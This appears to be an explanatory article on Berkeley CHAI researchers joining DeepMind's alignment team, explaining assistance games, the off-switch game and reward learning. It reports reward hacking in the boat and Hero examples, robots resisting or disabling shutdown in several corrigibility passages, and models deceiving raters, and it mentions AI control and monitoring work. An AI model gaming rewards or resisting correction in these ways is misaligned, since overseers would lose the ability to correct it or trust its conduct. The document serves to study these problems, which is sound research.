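# Berkeley-trained alignment researchers at DeepMind and the Alignment Newsletter

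## CHAI, DeepMind's safety team and the newsletter: the background

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and the safety team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, both research AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. From about 2020, researchers who had trained at CHAI and other university groups joined the DeepMind team, and two people from Berkeley, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, came to lead it. Shah had earned his doctorate at Berkeley, and Dragan was a professor who had belonged to CHAI since its launch. Shah also wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new alignment research that he started as a student in 2018 and continued after joining DeepMind. For about four years it was a common way into the field. These facts alone don't show how far the Berkeley and DeepMind traditions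 merged, because new hires don't necessarily change what their colleagues work on.

### What alignment means

The usual example is a boat in a video game. OpenAI trained a program to play a racing game by reinforcement learning, a method in which the program (the "agent") tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to favour the actions that earn more. The reward was the game's points, which a boat collects by passing over buoys along the track. The buoys in a lagoon beside the course kept reappearing, so the agent learned to circle there collecting points and never finished the race. This earned a high reward but was not what the designers wanted.

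Jan Leike, then a senior researcher on DeepMind's safety team, retold the story in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) and compared it with a second case. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that no human would have chosen, and the move turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. Both machines did something a person would not do, but only the boat failed, because the aim in Go was to win and AlphaGo won. Training machines to copy people is therefore not a full answer, since a perfect copy of a human player would never have found AlphaGo's move. Leike asked how to build agents that act as the user intends, even when they outdo the user.

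Some researchers use a narrower definition. When DeepMind advertised for alignment staff in May 2022, it said the failure it most wanted to avoid was an AI system knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. The boat would hardly count, since nothing suggests that the agent knew what its designers wanted. The narrower definition suits concerns about much more capable machines, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A badly chosen goal is harmless in a racing game but could do great harm in a system that can plan, persuade and write software better than its overseers. Many alignment researchers think the possible results include human extinction or a permanent loss of control. They call dangers of that size existential risks.

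### CHAI and how it trains people

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded CHAI and directs it. CHAI's launch notice, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, is dated 29 August 2016. The funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to start it. Dragan was among the founding investigators, along with Pieter Abbeel and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley and four professors at Cornell and the University of Michigan.

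Open Philanthropy funded the centre as much to develop researchers as to produce papers. It expected the centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps move into the field, and it hoped that a well-funded group at a major university would firmly establish the subject in mainstream machine learning. Its staff recorded a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

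CHAI's stated objective is to turn AI research as a whole towards "provably beneficial" systems. Russell (2023) explains in *Progress Report* that this means a system's makers must be able to prove that it will work across a wide range of expected and unexpected situations, not just that it seems to work. The centre's best-known line of work is the assistance game, a model in which a machine must infer the goal of the person it is helping.

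CHAI is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab and has no degree of its own. Prospective doctoral students apply to the university's ordinary graduate programmes. CHAI's *Work With Us* tells them that the centre cannot review their applications, but that its members will discuss supervision after admission. Students may therefore join CHAI late in their studies. Shah began his PhD in 2014 on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, and joined in his fourth year, according to his CHAI profile, *Rohin Shah*. Russell counted only four students who finished doctorates in the year to April 2023, during which the centre's student researchers published 32 papers.

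CHAI's postdoctoral fellows come for two years, with a possible third, and may lead projects and advise younger researchers. They need a PhD in a technical subject and a strong publication record, but they don't need to have worked on keeping AI under control, so the fellowship can bring in established researchers from other fields. The fellows listed in CHAI's *Our People* took their doctorates at Stanford, Brown, Oxford and Maryland, among other places.

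Interns have the shortest stay. Each spends three or four months on their own project, mentored by a CHAI doctoral student or postdoc, according to the announcement *CHAI internship applications are open due Nov 13*. CHAI (2020) asked applicants for a background in mathematics and computer science, preferred but did not require machine-learning research experience, and said the internship could lead to a workshop or conference paper. Interns also attend the weekly seminars and the annual workshop, where they meet the rest of the group.

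What an intern learns depends heavily on the mentor. The mentors on one list from CHAI include people who work on probabilistic inference, the effects of social-media ranking on political conflict, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. An intern can spend a summer at CHAI and hardly touch an assistance game. "Trained at CHAI" can mean several years under a Berkeley professor or a few months under a Berkeley student, and it is much weaker evidence of a shared outlook in the second case.

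### How DeepMind's safety team began

Nobody seems to have published a founding date for DeepMind's safety team. Business Insider reported three hires to an "AI safety group" in late 2016 and said it was unclear when the group had started. At least one person at DeepMind was already working on safety by then. In June 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on long-term risks, presented a paper on "interruptibility". According to the institute, they were looking for a way for human or automatic overseers to interrupt a learning agent safely and repeatedly. This is difficult because an agent that loses reward at every interruption may learn to avoid being stopped.

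None of the three recruits of 2016 had a doctorate from Berkeley. Victoria Krakovna had a PhD in statistics from Harvard and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk. Pedro Ortega had a PhD in machine learning from Cambridge. Leike had done his PhD under Marcus Hutter, a theorist at the Australian National University. According to 80,000 Hours, he then briefly held a postdoctoral post at the Future of Humanity Institute. Shah told Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 that DeepMind had a team for AGI safety "well before I joined the company".

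One of the team's early projects was very close to Berkeley's interests. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, including Leike and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Leike described the method in Wiblin and Harris's *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018). A person watches two short video clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one, or calls them equal. A neural network called the reward predictor learns from many such choices to predict how the person would judge new behaviour, and these predictions are converted into rewards. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximise those rewards. The researchers used this method to teach a simple simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but very hard to define in a formula.

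Leike openly described a weakness in the method. If people stopped giving feedback while the agent was still learning, its behaviour drifted away from anything the predictor had seen, and the predictor kept giving confident scores that were no longer reliable. In the Atari game *Hero*, where a player scores by shooting spiders, an agent learned to stand close to a spider, begin to fire and turn away. The predictor scored this as a hit every time, but the spider survived, so the agent could repeat the trick indefinitely. Collecting new human feedback during training fixed such problems.

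Reward learning means inferring what a person wants, in the form of a reward function, from their behaviour or feedback. Open Philanthropy listed it in 2016 as a likely topic for CHAI, under the heading of value alignment, and DeepMind had published a method for it by 2017. Both groups had therefore taken up the problem years before Shah left CHAI for DeepMind. Any later resemblance between their work on this topic could come from that common starting point rather than from researchers moving from Berkeley to London.

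### The team's present shape

The team has changed its name and divisions several times. In December 2019 Leike described a technical AGI safety team of roughly three parts. One modelled the incentives agents face in different situations, another studied how existing agents make decisions, and Leike's own worked on learning rewards from people at larger scale. He left for OpenAI in 2021. By May 2022 two teams did the main technical work. The Alignment team ran many small projects in search of new approaches, and the Scalable Alignment team tried to make the most promising ones work on DeepMind's largest models. Shah led Alignment and Geoffrey Irving led Scalable Alignment, according to *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*, a summary from March 2023. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group, to form Google DeepMind.

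The team's leaders have described its modern structure in two accounts. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, describe a team with two halves. AGI Alignment researched how to align advanced systems, while Frontier Safety tested Google's newest models for dangerous abilities and wrote the company's rules for handling them. Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team, with Legg as executive sponsor. Dragan also ran the larger organisation the team belonged to. It also included a group responsible for the safety training of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and another that worked on aligning AI with people who hold differing values and viewpoints.

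Two years on, in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) call the group the AGI Safety and Alignment Team and describe it as Google DeepMind's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. Much of the work now concerns Gemini. In one area, which they call Deep Alignment, the team studies how the later stages of training shape Gemini's behavior and tries to get improvements into the released product. Another area is monitoring, which includes reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The team also develops ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, builds tests to detect sabotage by a model, and continues to work on interpretability and a mathematical theory of agents. Frontier Safety has expanded beyond the team and now involves many groups across Google.

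Insiders wrote both documents, which are the best available evidence for who led what and how the work was divided. The documents are weaker evidence for their claims of influence, such as the claim that the team's work changed the whole field's opinion about written reasoning.

Some of the old team remains under the new name. Krakovna, one of the 2016 recruits, still describes herself as a member in her profile (*Victoria Krakovna*) at MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. Legg leads the company's AGI Safety Council, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The Berkeley researchers joined a group that already had its own members, projects and backers.

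### Shah and the newsletter

Shah announced the Alignment Newsletter on 9 April 2018, according to the page *Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI)* on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many alignment researchers read. Each issue summarised recent papers and blog posts about alignment, often with Shah's opinion. He finished at Berkeley in 2020 and went to DeepMind, where he now heads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team.

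### Research lineages, and what could join them

A research lineage is a line of researchers who share supervisors, problems and methods. Leike's early career is an example, and it also shows how misleading a lineage can be. Under Hutter he studied AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal general-purpose agent. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to run every possible computer program at once, but theorists can prove things about it. In 2016 Leike and Hutter published a paper on a related kind of agent with Tor Lattimore of the University of Alberta and Orseau, who was already at DeepMind. The paper won Leike a best student paper award, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016*. Within months Leike was also at DeepMind.

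A supervisor, a joint publication and a job connect Canberra to London, but Leike told the Future of Life Institute that he gave up theory at about the time he moved. He did so because reinforcement learning with large neural networks had begun to work in practice, there was very little theory to explain it, and experiments looked like the faster way to make agents safer. He kept a general picture of what an advanced agent might be like, but most of the technical detail of his thesis did not carry over.

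The Berkeley and DeepMind lineages could be connected by people moving from one to the other, reading the same texts, or writing papers together.

Researchers' moves are the easiest to establish, since CVs and staff pages give names and dates. It is harder to show how a move affected the new team's work. A newcomer brings skills and opinions, but the employer has its own priorities and models to work on. Convincing evidence would be a problem or method that the team took up only after someone arrived.

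Shared reading could spread ideas between two groups without anyone changing jobs, by giving them the same vocabulary and the same sense of which problems matter. A newsletter in which one person both chose and judged the material is an obvious way for this to happen. The influence of reading is hard to trace, though, because researchers cite the paper they used and seldom the summary that led them to it.

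Joint papers carry a public, dated list of authors but rarely show who supplied the idea. They also overlap with the other channels. Leike had published with a DeepMind researcher before he joined DeepMind, and a regular reader of a newsletter may later apply to work with its writer. A single relationship can therefore appear as shared reading, a joint paper and a hire, and counting all three as independent evidence overstates how closely the two groups are connected.

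## What CHAI trained its researchers to work on

If CHAI's people brought a distinctive idea from Berkeley to London, it was most likely the assistance game, since both groups already worked on reward learning in general. Dragan co-wrote the papers that set out CHAI's version of the game. She and Russell also supervised Shah's dissertation, in which he looked for an easily obtained source of information about what people want.

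### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from their behaviour. For example, a robot that watches a person make coffee every morning can infer that the person values coffee. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues pointed out two flaws in using this technique to align machines. The first is that a robot that adopts the inferred reward as its own will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's permanent objective to maximise the person's reward. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the technique assumes people act as efficiently as they can, as though no robot were watching, and someone making coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. The robot would learn more if the person stopped to show it where the spare coffee is, and if it asked what the buttons do.

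Their solution was to make the human and the robot partners in a game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). "Assistance game" is now the more common name. The game has these parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T, the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
- Θ, the possible values of a parameter θ (theta) that describes what the human wants
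- R, a reward function that gives the payoff for each state and pair of actions, for a given θ
- P₀, the probability distribution from which the starting state and θ come
- γ (gamma), a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

At the start, only the human learns θ. On each turn both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although the rules require neither. An earlier model by Alan Fern and others also had an assistant that must infer a user's goal, but it treated the user as part of the environment, with no reason to teach.

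In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human moves first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples and, working alone, would make two of them, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 on the first move to gain 4.1 on the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that in the best joint strategy the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55), whereas a human who ignored the robot would do so only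 when θ is exactly 0.5.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also proved that the game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker who cannot see θ. The robot can then play optimally by tracking the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering the game's history. This makes CIRL exponentially easier to solve than general cooperative games with hidden information, though it is still hard.

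In their experiment, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid before the robot acted alone. When the grid had two rewarding areas, an expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that spot's location. A demonstration chosen to teach visited both areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better on every measure after the teaching demonstrations. The researchers acknowledged that their optimal solutions assume someone can program both the human and the robot to coordinate, which nobody can do with a real person.

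### The off-switch game

Even without a survival instinct, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off because, as Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, the robot is considering an action worth some unknown amount U to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer by announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the switch.

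Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. (These numbers are an illustration and don't come from the paper.)

| Robot's choice | Good action (probability 0.6) | Bad action (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 6 |
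| Defer to a person who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −20e | 6 − 14e |

Deferring to a good judge is best because the human's decision carries information about U. The human blocks the action only when it would do harm, so the robot keeps the good outcome and avoids the bad one. More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human decides rationally, the robot never loses by deferring, and it gains if it thinks the action could be good or bad. They write the gain as Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0), where E means expected value and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. In the example, Δ is 6 − 0 = 6.

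Human error reduces the gain from deferring. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 20e, or 6 − 14e. This falls to 0 at e = 3/7, about 43%, and above that the robot does better to switch itself off than to ask. A robot that is sure the action is worth +10 has even less incentive to defer, because deferring gets it 10(1 − e), which is less than 10 for any error rate above zero. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the child is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

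People probably don't make mistakes at a constant rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, using π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the person in the example blocks the good action 27% of the time but allows the bad one 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 3.4.

"The Off-Switch Game" finds that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to defer but less able to help, and a robot designed to be as uncertain as possible would be nearly useless. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

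Later work extended the result to other kinds of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) modelled a human with limited reasoning ability and confirmed that a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. That uncertainty may not be enough in these models.

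### Preferences in the state of the world

A robot in an assistance game has to start with some belief about the human, and human feedback takes effort to collect. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah argued that a robot can learn some of what people want without asking for feedback. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot that enters a room with an unbroken vase can infer that someone has probably been avoiding it. Such inferences are most useful for learning what should stay as it is, which people often forget to mention.

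Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned the idea into an algorithm. The robot sees only the present state, s₀. It doesn't know what the human, Alice, did beforehand, so it adds up the probabilities of all the histories h that could have led there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σₕ p(h, s₀ | θ)

The probability of each history is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at every step by the chance that a person with preferences θ would choose the action taken and the chance that this action would lead to the next state. The model assumes that Alice chooses almost at random between options of similar value but nearly always picks one that is much better.

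Take a room with a vase in the middle, again with invented numbers. Alice has crossed the room once. She could go left around the vase, right around it, or straight across, which would break it. If she cares about the vase, the probabilities of these routes are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. If she doesn't care, they are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, because straight across is quickest. The robot finds the vase intact, which rules out the last route. The likelihood of this state is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 if she cares and 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 if she doesn't. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

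P(cares | intact) = (0.5 × 0.96) / (0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.71

If Alice has made five independent crossings and the vase is still intact, the likelihoods become 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82 and 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01, and the probability that she cares rises to about 0.99. A vase in a corner where she would never walk survives whatever she wants, so both likelihoods are close to 1 and the robot learns almost nothing from it.

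A robot that pursued only the preferences inferred this way would tend to leave everything as it found it, which Shah calls "status quo bias". To address this, he used the assistance model, in which the robot forms its initial belief about the human's reward from the state of the room and updates it through later interaction. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) fits the idea into a broader theory that treats many kinds of human behaviour as choices that reveal a reward. In the paper's example, a robot sees an untrodden carpet beside a paved path and infers that it should keep off the carpet too.

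### What the experiments found

In their 2019 paper, Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds. In most of them, the robot received an incomplete instruction, such as "go to the purple door", and had to infer the rest from the state of the room. They compared it with three other robots. One followed the instruction literally, another was also penalised for changing anything, and the third used relative reachability, which penalises a robot for making states of the world harder to reach. Krakovna, Orseau, Legg and Miljan Martic had proposed that method in 2018, and the Berkeley researchers also took the idea for one of their tests from them. Berkeley students were therefore building on the DeepMind team's work before Shah moved there.

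The borrowed test added a toy train that moves on its own. The robot with the penalty for change immediately broke the train, because that kept it in one place. Shah's algorithm left both the train and the vase intact. In another test, the robot using Shah's algorithm received no instruction but could see apples in a basket near some trees. It inferred that Alice wanted apples picked and picked them, which none of the other methods did. It was also the only one to keep a battery-powered train running when the instruction didn't mention the train. But its inference in that test was partly wrong. It concluded that Alice disliked batteries, because one was missing and the algorithm could hardly tell whether she wanted to get rid of batteries or keep the train running.

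Shah's algorithm failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, and the robot walked straight over it. The two methods that penalise change avoided this vase. Shah's algorithm also avoided it once the researchers stopped telling it where Alice had started, because some of the histories it then considered would have taken her past the vase. If the algorithm assumed Alice had been acting for much longer than she had, it still learned what to avoid but undervalued the apples, since someone who picks two apples in 100 steps can't want them much. The experiments relied on hand-written descriptions of what might matter and full knowledge of how each world worked, which the researchers called unrealistic assumptions.

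In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues tried to move beyond grids, where a computer can list every possible history. David Lindner of ETH Zurich, who later joined DeepMind, did the work at CHAI. The algorithm, Deep RLSP, trains neural networks to simulate backwards from the observed state, producing plausible histories. It then simulates forwards from the start of those histories, acting on its current guess about the reward, and compares the results. If the guess is that Alice wants the vase broken, the vase breaks in the forward runs but is intact in the backward runs, so the algorithm lowers the reward it assigns to broken vases.

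The results on simulated robots were mixed. The researchers gave Deep RLSP a single snapshot of an expert running a two-legged robot, the half-cheetah, backwards. Deep RLSP scored 5,730, against 13,361 for the expert. A much simpler method, which rewarded the robot for being in states similar to the snapshot, scored 12,443. The simpler method also did better at running forwards from one snapshot, but it failed almost completely at balancing a pendulum, where it scored 6 out of 1,000 and Deep RLSP scored 303. These scores are averages over only three training runs.

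Deep RLSP's clearest advantage was in copying unusual skills. From one snapshot of the half-cheetah balancing on its front leg, it learned to balance and move slowly forward, though it sometimes fell over. The simpler methods produced nothing similar. Jumping was harder and needed 50 snapshots for a close match. The researchers judged these skills by watching videos, because there was no true reward to measure them against and their numerical comparison was inconclusive. They also found the backward-running networks hard to train, and they assumed that a single person had shaped the environment. The experiments show that one state can contain a surprising amount of information, but they are a long way from producing a robot that could learn a household's preferences by looking around.

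### Objections and replies

The off-switch result assumes that the robot correctly models how the human's behaviour relates to what the human wants. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gave an example of what can happen when this assumption fails. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases a programming error has reversed a sign, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ. This is always more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it and has no incentive to obey an off switch. In 5% of all cases the result is −50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average.

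Hard-coding the robot to shut down on command brought the expected value back up to 0.9, unless the robot could find a way around the switch. Carey concluded that designers should want a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified piece of code rather than on a perfect theory of human values. Smitha Milli and colleagues had suggested a partial safeguard, in which the robot would follow orders for a trial period and check whether its model predicted them. Carey replied that this check catches only some errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed faulty models as a subject for future work.

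The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised a related objection called "fully updated deference". A machine defers because the human knows something it doesn't, so its reason for deferring disappears once it has learned all it can. This is harmless if it has learned the right values, but if its learning rule leads to the wrong ones, it will no longer accept correction. A machine that foresees this may resist shutdown earlier so that it can finish learning and then act. The off-switch paper had noted a version of this problem, in which a robot that can learn about the human in other ways may disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

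Russell and Yudkowsky answered each other in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that MIRI's example works only if the designers give zero probability to what people actually want. He said an AI that started with a broad range of possibilities would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. He added that an AI whose final values were 0.1% off would probably still serve people much better than their own unaided efforts. Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, not when it becomes certain. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write would settle far from human values. The blog's author saw the central question as whether the AI can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. If it can, Carey's example shows why uncertainty alone offers little protection.

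*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) strengthens the critics' case. A corrigible agent is willing to accept correction, including shutdown. The paper proves that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can satisfy all five standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a certain class, which includes environments where the agent can tamper with its own reward. It proposes separate reward functions in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. This resembles Carey's advice, since accepting shutdown no longer depends on the machine's estimate of human preferences.

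Other critics doubt that the theory can be applied to real systems. Berkeley researchers have made some progress on scale. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presented an exponentially faster way to solve the games and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. But seven years later, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, 2025) still described assistance games as explored only in simple settings. It tries to scale them up, and argues that this is worthwhile because training on human ratings can reward an assistant for deceiving its user, while an assistance game removes that incentive. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) has since presented the first provably efficient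 learning algorithms for repeated assistance games.

Even with faster algorithms, designers can't simply insert uncertainty about human goals into a modern AI system, because they don't write the program themselves. Deep learning searches for a program that performs well in training. Designers can reward helpful behaviour, but many different programs would behave equally well in training. Russell replied in 2022 that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program, as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero combined it with a conventional search.

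The success of language models prompted another complaint about the household-robot examples. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) had described, for a general audience, a cleaning robot that breaks things because its reward function doesn't mention them. Critics later said that language models had learned much of the common sense this robot lacked from text, and that researchers should admit that a problem they once took seriously was easier than expected. Others answered that they had never thought household robots were the hard part. They worried mainly about machines whose plans people couldn't understand, and machines that behaved well only until they could safely stop. The complaint is stronger against the household-robot examples than against the off-switch game, because a machine can know exactly what people want and still have no incentive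 to obey them.

Shah has largely accepted the criticism of his early views. He says that in late 2017 he saw alignment as constructing a utility function for an AI to maximise, which he now thinks was clearly wrong. By mid-2019 he was probably less worried about small errors in such a function, but he continued some of the projects, partly because he needed to write a thesis. He also warns against reading too much into the motives stated in conference papers, since reviewers could object to any mention of AGI. He gave this account years later and admits that it makes his thinking look tidier than it was. If it is broadly right, he had moved away from the premise of his dissertation before he left Berkeley.

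## Who moved from Berkeley and other universities to DeepMind

At least nine people who had spent time at CHAI later worked at DeepMind. Only four (Shah, Michael Dennis, Scott Emmons and Erik Jenner) were doctoral students at Berkeley. Dragan was a professor there, and the other four were CHAI interns.

| Person | At CHAI | At DeepMind from | Role at DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | PhD student, finished 2020 | By 1 January 2021 | Research scientist, now head of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team |
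| Matthew Rahtz | Intern, 2018 | Unknown | Research engineer |
| Neel Nanda | Intern, about 2021 | Unknown | Leads language-model interpretability |
| Alex Turner | Intern, then research fellow, 2022–23 | 2023 or later | Research scientist, Scalable Alignment |
| Michael Dennis | PhD student, 2016–23 | 2023 or later | Researcher, team unknown |
| Anca Dragan | Professor since the 2016 launch | Announced February 2024 | Director, AI Safety and Alignment |
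| Erik Jenner | Intern, then PhD student from 2022 | February 2025 | Research scientist |
| Scott Emmons | PhD student | By July 2025 | Research scientist, since departed |
| David Lindner | Intern | By July 2025 | Researcher |

The two July 2025 dates come from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that lists each author's employer. It shows where people worked that month but not when they started.

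### Shah's rise inside the team

On 1 January 2021, CHAI reported in *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* that Shah was a research scientist on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. Some profile sites put the move in 2022, which can't be right.

The team was about four years old when he arrived. In the recruiting post *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, Shah (2025) dates the team to 2016, the year of the three early hires. When Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021, the team lost a senior specialist in reward learning at about the time it gained someone with a thesis on the same subject, though this may be a coincidence.

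Shah became a leader after joining DeepMind. He was running the Alignment team by May 2022, less than a year and a half after CHAI's notice, and by August 2024 he was one of four people leading the larger group that grew out of it. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) names him as its head. Because DeepMind promoted him after seeing his work there, his position is weaker evidence of how much it valued Berkeley training than an outside appointment to the same job would be.

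### Dragan's appointment

Dragan joined Google DeepMind as head of AI Safety and Alignment, a new organisation the company announced on 21 February 2024. Wiggers (2024) reported in the TechCrunch article *Google DeepMind announces AI Safety and Alignment* that it combined the company's existing safety teams with a new team for AGI safety. The other teams were to build safeguards into the Gemini models. Their early priorities included preventing bad medical advice, protecting children and limiting the amplification of bias.

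Wiggers asked why Google needed a new AGI team in the United States when the Scalable Alignment team in London already worked on the same problem. Google told him little, so he speculated that the company wanted a group near its headquarters. Shah, however, wrote in his recruiting post that the Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams evolved into the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. If that is right, most of the people Dragan took charge of already worked at DeepMind.

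She is also an awkward example of a Berkeley-trained researcher, because she took her first degree at Jacobs University Bremen and her doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon. She told Wiggers that her doctoral work was about robots that infer people's goals and make their own goals clear to people, and that her interest in value alignment began there. She had therefore already worked on inferring goals when she came to Berkeley, where she later helped develop the assistance game. Her Berkeley lab, InterACT, studies how robots can work with and around people. She had also been a staff research scientist at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars.

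Dragan's stated aims for the new organisation were close to CHAI's. She wanted models to understand human preferences more robustly, "to know what they don't know", and to work with people to find out what those people need. She also wanted models to resist deliberate attacks and to allow for differences and changes in people's values. Her suggested methods included estimating a model's uncertainty well and having it ask for confirmation before any decision with serious consequences. A model that did this would resemble the robot that defers to a human in the off-switch game.

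But asking users to confirm important actions is also ordinary product design, and a new director's email to a journalist is weak evidence of what her staff went on to do. Dragan also said it was an open problem how to be confident that a model won't misbehave on rare occasions that testing is unlikely to find.

She thought that Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and Legg had wanted her partly for her research and partly for her attitude to risk. In her view, work on present-day harms and work on catastrophic ones often use the same techniques and help each other. This view suited her job, which would cover both Gemini's everyday safety and research on AGI. Axios reported in August 2026, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, that Hassabis was becoming the unit's chairman.

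Wiggers also questioned whether someone could direct work on such grave risks while dividing her time between Google and a university. Dragan replied that the research at her lab and at DeepMind was complementary. Unlike Shah, who changed employers, she seems to have kept both posts. Her profile on the site of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, lists her as director of AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind and associate professor at Berkeley. In September 2026 she and Shah were both still writing for Google DeepMind, whose essay series, the DeepMind Institute, published their joint case for keeping AI reasoning readable.

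### The other doctoral students

Emmons and Jenner both studied under Russell and knew the assistance game well. According to CHAI, they were to mentor an intern together on a version of the game in which the players see only part of their situation and have limited computing power. Emmons later took on an intern to study what happens when the AI can observe more than the human. Emmons and Jenner were the people most likely to bring the theory of assistance games into DeepMind's daily work.

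Jenner's and Emmons's summaries of their own work suggest that they moved to other problems. Jenner joined the AGI Safety and Alignment Team in February 2025, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner*, and works mainly on AI control, the design of safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them. His change of focus began at Berkeley, where his doctoral projects included stress-testing monitors that check a model's internal activity for signs of trouble. Emmons's summary, MATS's *Scott Emmons*, also emphasizes monitoring, in his case of a model's written reasoning. At least by the time DeepMind hired Jenner, a Berkeley student's speciality could already be quite close to the team's plans.

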